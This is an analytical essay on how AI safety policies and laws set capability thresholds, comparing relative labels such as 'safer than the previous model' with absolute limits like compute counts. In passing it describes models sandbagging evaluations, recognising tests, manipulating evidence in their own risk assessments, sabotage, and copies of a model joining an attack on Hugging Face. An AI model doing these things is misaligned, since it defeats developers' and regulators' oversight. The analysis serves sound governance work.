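An absolute threshold can still depend on a subjective judgement. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could keep its basic safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or signal danger too early. It now says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

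In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This promise replaced the hard question of whether a model had reached an absolute level with the easier one of whether it was better than a particular older model.

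Companies can also move a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold from models that could significantly help people develop novel weapons to models that can stand in for scarce experts. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that a shortage of top experts is only one possible obstacle. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the threat it worries about.

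The critic's logic is right, because a model that saves a weapons team months of work without replacing its leading scientist could meet the old description but not the new one. The old threshold may still have been too low, since a threshold that many harmless models cross isn't much use either. But "has not crossed CB-2" means something different in system cards from after May than in earlier ones. The commentary also points out that the system card calls the change a clarification, while the policy calls it a revision.

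### When the threshold is a speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the old pace. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods make it three times as effective, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

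This absolute label is strange because it measures a rate. Progress is the difference between newer and older models, so the company has to compare many pairs of models before it can compare the result with a fixed standard. To meet that standard, the pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

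The July revision clarified a case that had caused confusion. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace, but AI tools doubled it back to that pace, the threshold would not be met, even though AI would account for half of the progress. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

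In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's 10 November filing with the US securities regulator, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

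The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, which also suggests that a doubling was close, though Anthropic may have used a different measure. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, likewise describes the decision as a reassessment of future risk that doesn't necessarily reflect a recent technical discovery.

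But some duties in the policy depend on whether a model meets this threshold. Anthropic calls such a model "highly capable" and promises an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers one. It is unclear whether these duties begin when the company has met the threshold but its newest released model has not.

### Safer than the last model

The safety overview that OpenAI published with Astra uses both absolute and relative labels. "Critical" is an absolute label, while five of the overview's seven main points compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as harder to jailbreak, better aligned, less likely to take destructive actions at work and safer with difficult requests, but also harder to monitor.

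These comparisons help someone choose between the two models, but they are less useful for judging whether Astra's safeguards match its Critical rating. If Sol did something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000 and Astra in one out of 2,000, Astra would still do so 500 times in a million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage Astra could do each time, and OpenAI's classification implies that the damage could be greater than before.

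Sol is also a poor standard of safety, since copies of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic has also used a comparison to measure its safeguards. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding as many jailbreaks, or ways around its filters, as the hundreds of people it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system had met this goal by October, compared with bounties run from April to September on the biological weapons filters. This is good evidence that the system is a capable attacker, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks both the system and the bounty participants missed. The goal would also have been easier to reach if fewer skilled people had taken part. Anthropic says it aims to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, who were not part of the comparison.

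### Safety cases

Developers increasingly present their reasons for going ahead as a safety case, an idea from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Since version 3 of its policy, Anthropic has asked for "strong arguments" about risk instead of a fixed list of controls for each capability level, because it found such lists too rigid.

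Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this kind about misaligned models. It has eight main claims, and they rest on several kinds of comparison:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is a claim about what they can't do, much like the evidence of incapability that can make a model trusted.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. One of four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models points that way.
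- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's precautions would probably stop it. People and other AI models read what a model writes and does, and can flag or block anything suspicious, so this claim depends partly on how able those evaluators are compared with the model.

Each supporting claim for the second point is weaker than the conclusion. Anthropic rates two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", but concludes "very unlikely" from all four. That is reasonable if the four are independent, since independent pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but less so if they share a flaw. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. If earlier models did so too, both their good record and the new models' good test results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

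Anthropic also warns that abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, which is the obvious weakness of any argument from earlier models.

The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so a model under evaluation also reviewed the argument about itself. The review may have caught mistakes, but it can't justify much more trust in the assessment. Anthropic's own policy says that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that developers should then examine whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

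The claim about covert capabilities doesn't fit the pattern of absolute thresholds and relative defences, because it is a defence that depends mainly on the model's own level of capability. In its policy, Anthropic expects the case for a model that is only just plausibly dangerous to be simple and to rely heavily on limits to the model's capabilities. As models become more capable, a developer has to rely more on monitoring and on evidence about their propensities, which makes the argument more relative.

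### Not more capable than a model already assessed

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards base part of their risk assessment on a comparison with another Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier set by the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes the comparison more fully. It states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying signs.

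The argument that a new model is no more capable than the previous one doesn't weaken with repetition, but the argument that it is only slightly more capable does. Suppose a company has carefully assessed a model that scores 60 on some scale and found the risk low. If each of the next ten models scores 60 or less, the original assessment is still some evidence about the tenth. But if each only has to score within three points of the one before, the tenth could score 90.

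Any mistake in the original assessment carries over to the argument. The argument also relies on overall capability, but a model that is no better overall may be better at one dangerous task. Anthropic also ran separate tests on Opus 5, so it did not rely on the comparison alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses both kinds of label in one sentence, describing the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Readers learn from the absolute label that the risk is not yet a concern, if Anthropic is right, and from the relative label that it is rising. Companies could easily give both labels more often.

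### How small steps add up

Comparison with an earlier model mattered more in the first safety policies, which used it to decide when to test. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after pretraining. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's draft policy, describes more frequent testing, with at least one round for every doubling of effective compute.

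These triggers are relative, but meeting one only leads to testing. A model with four times the effective compute of its predecessor might still be harmless, so the developer tests whether it is dangerous.

The right interval between tests depends on how suddenly a dangerous ability can appear. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that another important change could therefore take place within a threefold increase. Such a change could begin and finish between two tests spaced a factor of four apart in compute, but if developers tested at every doubling, at least one test would fall during the change.

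Whether a new model must be tested also depends on which earlier model the company compares it with. Suppose a company tests one model and then trains five more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, and its rule is to test after a fourfold increase. If it compares each model with the one just before it, it never has to test any of the five, although the fifth has 243 times the effective compute of the tested model. If it compares each with the last model it tested, it has to test the second, which has nine times as much.

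Anthropic once allowed for this kind of uncertainty with a safety buffer meant to leave a sixfold margin in compute before a model reached a dangerous level. It dropped the buffer in 2024. In its review of the first year, Anthropic acknowledged that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict a margin.

The current policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically, and an analysis in a system card counts. The baseline can therefore rise with each release, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger the requirement. Anthropic reduces this problem by also publishing a risk report every three to six months, which covers all its public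 models and must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

A more direct remedy is to fix the reference point. Anthropic did this when it tied its sabotage reports to Opus 4.5, since a later model can clearly exceed Opus 4.5 even if it is only slightly better than its immediate predecessor. A footnote to CB-2 also fixes the reference point. Under it, the test is whether a team would otherwise need a leading specialist in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Suppose each generation of models raises a team's chance of success by two percentage points. The sixth generation after 2023 then adds only two points compared with the fifth, but 12 points compared with the models of 2023. Without the footnote, a company could compare each model with the previous one and truthfully report a small effect every time.

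### Exceptions that depend on other people

One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, depends on how people use a model and how closely they monitor it. A model meets the threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it is capable enough that it could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage. Anthropic could bring a model below the threshold by removing its access to those assets, without making it less capable.

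Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. Whether sabotage is noticed depends on who is looking for it, so this threshold is partly relative to the evaluator, unlike the thresholds for weapons.

Other exceptions depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same model could therefore require a delay in March but not in June if another company caught up in between. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk.

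The policy's rationale is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence on safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms, including that this version of the policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Both the rationale and the criticism are accurate. A rule that depends on competitors avoids a pointless sacrifice when others won't stop, but it also lets every company justify continuing by pointing to the others.

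Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. To limit misuse of this argument, its policy requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. When the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

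Anthropic can also pause when no rule requires it to. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Discussing its effect on Anthropic's competitive position, he noted that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

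### Familiar words with other meanings

Much of the vocabulary in these documents also appears in the research papers, but with different meanings. In Anthropic's policy, "trusted" describes people: trusted users can work without some of the filters. Under the company's 2024 plans, users would earn that status through a check of their trustworthiness and their intended use of the model. OpenAI's "trusted testers" are also people. Neither company's use of the word implies anything about whether a model is scheming.

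Anthropic's policy mostly uses "strong" to describe arguments, evidence and safeguards, and uses "weakest" to describe the protections of careless developers. OpenAI's overview of Astra doesn't label models weak or strong either, although it calls Astra "stronger" at respecting security boundaries, which describes behaviour. Anthropic's 2024 plans for monitoring did pair a "simpler" model with an "advanced" one, but the reason Anthropic gave for using the simpler model first was speed and cost, not trust.

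Some labels that look like levels of ability are names for safeguards. Before October 2024, "ASL-3" could describe a model as well as its protections, but since then it has described only the protections. The names of Anthropic's latest models can mislead in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of a single model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Mythos completes a task that Fable refuses, the difference reflects those safeguards rather than a capability gap.

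In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages severe risks. The new framework takes both the label for the models it covers and the definition of that label from Californian and European law.

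## Relative and absolute labels in laws and international reports

Legislators have to specify which models a law covers before they know who will supervise each one. European lawmakers compare a model with the other models on the market, while California and New York measure the computing power used to train it. None of these definitions compares a model with its evaluator.

### A definition that moves and a number that doesn't

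The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes frontier AI in almost the same way.

The standard rises whenever someone builds a better model. Suppose the best model in January scores 80 on a test of general ability and another company's model scores 79. By December the best model scores 95. The other model still scores 79, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. The definition also does not specify how close a match must be, so it is unclear whether 79 was enough in January.

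The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on the same comparison. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, even a serious danger is not a systemic risk if many older models also pose it.

This definition would be hard to apply without a more practical test, so the EU AI Act adds a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, including after an alert from a scientific panel (ai-act-law.eu), so a model trained with less computation can still be covered.

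The threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it, which Article 51 requires when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". More and more companies can afford that much computation. In a July 2025 statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. The European Commission likewise describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

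The experts suggested that the Commission could update the number, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or use thresholds based on something other than computation. It could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Regulators could replace the number with a direct measure of capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method. The study is for the Commission's research centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position. The centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* explains that the method uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of test scores that best account for the differences between models. This reduces many benchmark scores to one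 or a few numbers, which regulators could use to see which models are among the most capable.

A threshold based on benchmark scores is closer to the legal definition than a count of operations is. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks and the cut-off, and replace the benchmarks when models get nearly everything right.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter also lets a company compare a new model with one already on the market, called the safe reference model. If the company treats the new model as "similarly safe or safer", it can skip some of the chapter's requirements.

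The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It either went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or has been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company knows enough about how it works. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models. For another company's model, the company would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.
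- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. The company has to leave a margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report.

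The comparison applies to one risk at a time. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of benchmark tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70 | 68 |
| Biological weapons | 40 | 39 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 58 |

If the new model meets the other conditions, it is similarly safe with regard to biological weapons but not cyberattacks. The company would then need independent external evaluators only for the cyberattack risk. If the model is one of its most capable, the company would also still have to give the AI Office an updated report every six months, because the exemption from these updates requires the model to be similarly safe for every risk the company has identified.

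If a model is similarly safe, the company also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report. The company still has to carry out its own risk assessment.

The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already examined. It is less useful for a company's best new model, which will usually score higher than any earlier model. Anthropic made a similar argument when it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, but the Code requires a comparison for each risk.

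"Safer" here can mean less capable, so a model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would also look safer. The chapter tries to prevent this by requiring companies to minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations, but that is hard when a model can tell it is being tested.

The reference model must also remain acceptable for the comparison to hold. If it loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or meet the requirements it had skipped, which limits how long it can rely on a bad comparison. However, the chapter doesn't expressly stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next model, so minor gains could add up over several releases.

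The chapter separately exempts a model from its security requirements, which protect against theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Securing such a model would achieve little, since a thief could download a better one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that gap persists, a leading model could qualify for this exemption within about a year without having changed.

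### "Frontier model" in California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

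The law defines "frontier" by a fixed quantity of computation, although the word normally refers to the most advanced models of the day. A model from 2025 that exceeded that quantity will still be a frontier model under this definition in 2035, even if phones can run better models by then. The legislature anticipated this problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. But the threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it.

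New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same definition. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't require a yearly review of the definition, but from 2028 a state office will publish annual reports that may recommend changes to the law.

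The original version also required the computation to have cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. That would have made the label depend on the price of computing. If a training run cost $160 million one year and $80 million two years later, the original version would have covered the first model but not an identical one trained later.

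Both states reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York previously defined this group by computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained an identical model would only have to publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses.

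Both states require large developers to define for themselves the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, and developers can face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks. The EU's Code also leaves the thresholds to companies, but the thresholds must be measurable and include at least one level that the model hasn't reached. In all three places, the law mainly determines which companies must set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

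### What this means for a reader who knows "strong"

The legal labels differ in what they compare a model with and in how long the standard lasts.

| Label | What the model is compared with | When the standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities (EU) | The most advanced general-purpose models | When someone builds a better model |
| Presumed high-impact capabilities (EU) | 10^25 operations | When the Commission amends the number |
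| Similarly safe or safer (EU Code) | A reference model | When the company uses a different reference model |
| Exempt from security requirements (EU Code) | Any downloadable model | When someone releases a better downloadable model |
| Frontier model (California and New York) | 10^26 operations | When the legislature amends the number |

Suppose a company trains model A with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses it to check the work of model B, which took 3 × 10^26. A researcher would probably call A weak and B strong. Both are presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU, but only B is a frontier model in California. If the company replaces A with a much stronger evaluator, B becomes the weaker model of the pair, but its legal labels stay the same.

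A model labeled strong in a research paper may also be far below every threshold in these laws. The strong student in Anthropic's 2026 experiment had four billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that model would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens of text to reach 10^25 operations, and developers normally use a small fraction of that.

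Under the California and New York laws, one kind of catastrophic risk is that a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Whether oversight is meaningful presumably depends on how well the overseer understands what the model is doing, but neither law specifies how capable the overseer has to be.

Under the EU's Code, companies must tell the AI Office how they use a model to oversee or evaluate other models, so the office could learn which model checks which. But they don't have to measure the capability gap between a model and the one it checks.

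### How "expert-level" loses its details

Research terms reach public documents partly because the same people and papers contribute to both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 100 people took part, and the organisers tried to accommodate different groups' terminology. A document like this has little room to describe the conditions of each experiment.

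In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that biochemical misuse capabilities "have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks". The phrase "on some benchmarks" usefully limits the claim to tests rather than laboratory work. But the sentence doesn't name the models, benchmarks or test dates, and "PhD-level" could describe a new graduate or a professor with 30 years in the field.

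The main text of the same edition reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. "High" is also a label, and its meaning depends on the developer's policy.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define one kind of catastrophic risk as a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The laws specify the harm precisely, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but they don't define "expert-level". It could mean help as good as an expert would give a beginner, or help that even an expert would find useful. A model could offer the first kind without the second, much as it could cross Anthropic's CB-1 threshold without crossing CB-2.

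If legislators name a benchmark in a law, the law depends on a test that may be useless in two years. They could still describe the people a label refers to in more detail. The EU's Code does this when it describes the attackers that a company must defend its models against. One group is roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This label is also absolute, but two people applying it would be much more likely to agree.

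The American laws more clearly exclude information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same recipe, but not a competitor's model that would also have provided it.

The main text of the 2026 Singapore Consensus keeps more of the original detail about "evaluation awareness". Bengio and colleagues name Apollo Research as the tester and report its conclusion that its tests of "Claude 4.6" could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. They don't say how often the model mentioned being tested, or whether "Claude 4.6" means Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Their summary mentions evaluation awareness only as an example of "control-undermining AI tendencies" and names no model or test.

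The EU's Code gives a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as an example of deception, though its definition doesn't use the term "sandbagging". The example combines sandbagging with evaluation awareness, which researchers usually treat separately.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

The ordinary sense of "trusted" is much more common in public documents than the technical one. One aim of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a section on building a "trusted ecosystem", in which people can adopt AI with confidence.

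| | Trustworthy AI in public documents | A trusted model in research on scheming |
|---|---|---|
| What the label is about | Whether a system is safe, reliable and secure enough to use | Whether there is good evidence that a model isn't working against its developers |
| Who needs the trust | Users, businesses and the public | The developer, especially when one model checks another |
| Typical evidence | Tests, audits, security measures and a record of reliable use | Tests showing that the model is too limited to scheme |
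| A simple model that often makes mistakes | Probably doesn't qualify | Can qualify |
| A capable, reliable model that could scheme | May qualify | Doesn't qualify without further evidence |

Someone who confuses the two meanings might assume that a product with a good safety record has passed the test for a trusted model.

Bengio and colleagues call for ways of verifying that AI systems supervising other AI systems "are themselves trustworthy". Here the word covers both meanings, honesty and competence, so a reader who sees a supervisor called trustworthy can't tell which of the two a test has established.

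The same document proposes using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for AI agents. This resembles the reasoning behind trusted models, since the guardrail is supposed to be safer partly because of what it can't do.

### Certainty or keeping pace

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that a company can work out before training whether its model will exceed it. Suppose a company plans to use 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The total is about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can make roughly the same estimate.

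California's reviewers must consider these advantages when they recommend a new definition: whether developers can apply it before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on comparison with the most advanced models does badly on all three. A company would have to predict how capable its own model will be and what its competitors will have released by then. It could also dispute which benchmarks to use and how close counts as a match, and so delay enforcement for a long time.

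The number has the opposite weakness, because a fixed amount of computation produces more capability as training methods improve. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is well below California's number, and a year later an equally capable model could be trained with less than the EU's number too. The laws would then miss some models as capable as the ones they were written for. They would also cover more models that are not near the frontier, because many companies would be training models large enough to exceed the numbers.

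A definition that moves with the frontier avoids the first of these problems but makes the second worse. Suppose five models can help someone build a biological weapon this year, and all five are at the frontier. In three years, 50 models can, but only five of them are at the frontier. A law that applies only to frontier models would then not cover the other 45, although they would be as dangerous as the five it covers today.

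There is still a case for concentrating on the frontier, because new dangers will probably appear there first and regulators have few staff. Once dozens of models have an ability and some are free to download, supervising a few companies may do less good than preparing for misuse. However, the California legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

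A number therefore seems better for deciding which companies have to test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU's combination is sensible in principle, because the presumption gives companies some certainty and the Commission can still add a model that the number misses. But it works well only if the Commission keeps the number up to date and has enough skilled staff to judge the exceptions. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the Commission had enough staff, and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

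The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of a 2024 bill that never became law, describes a plan for a state agency to set the computation threshold from 2027. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, so it could have updated the threshold more quickly. But a developer might have started training under one threshold and finished under another, unless the agency exempted runs already in progress.
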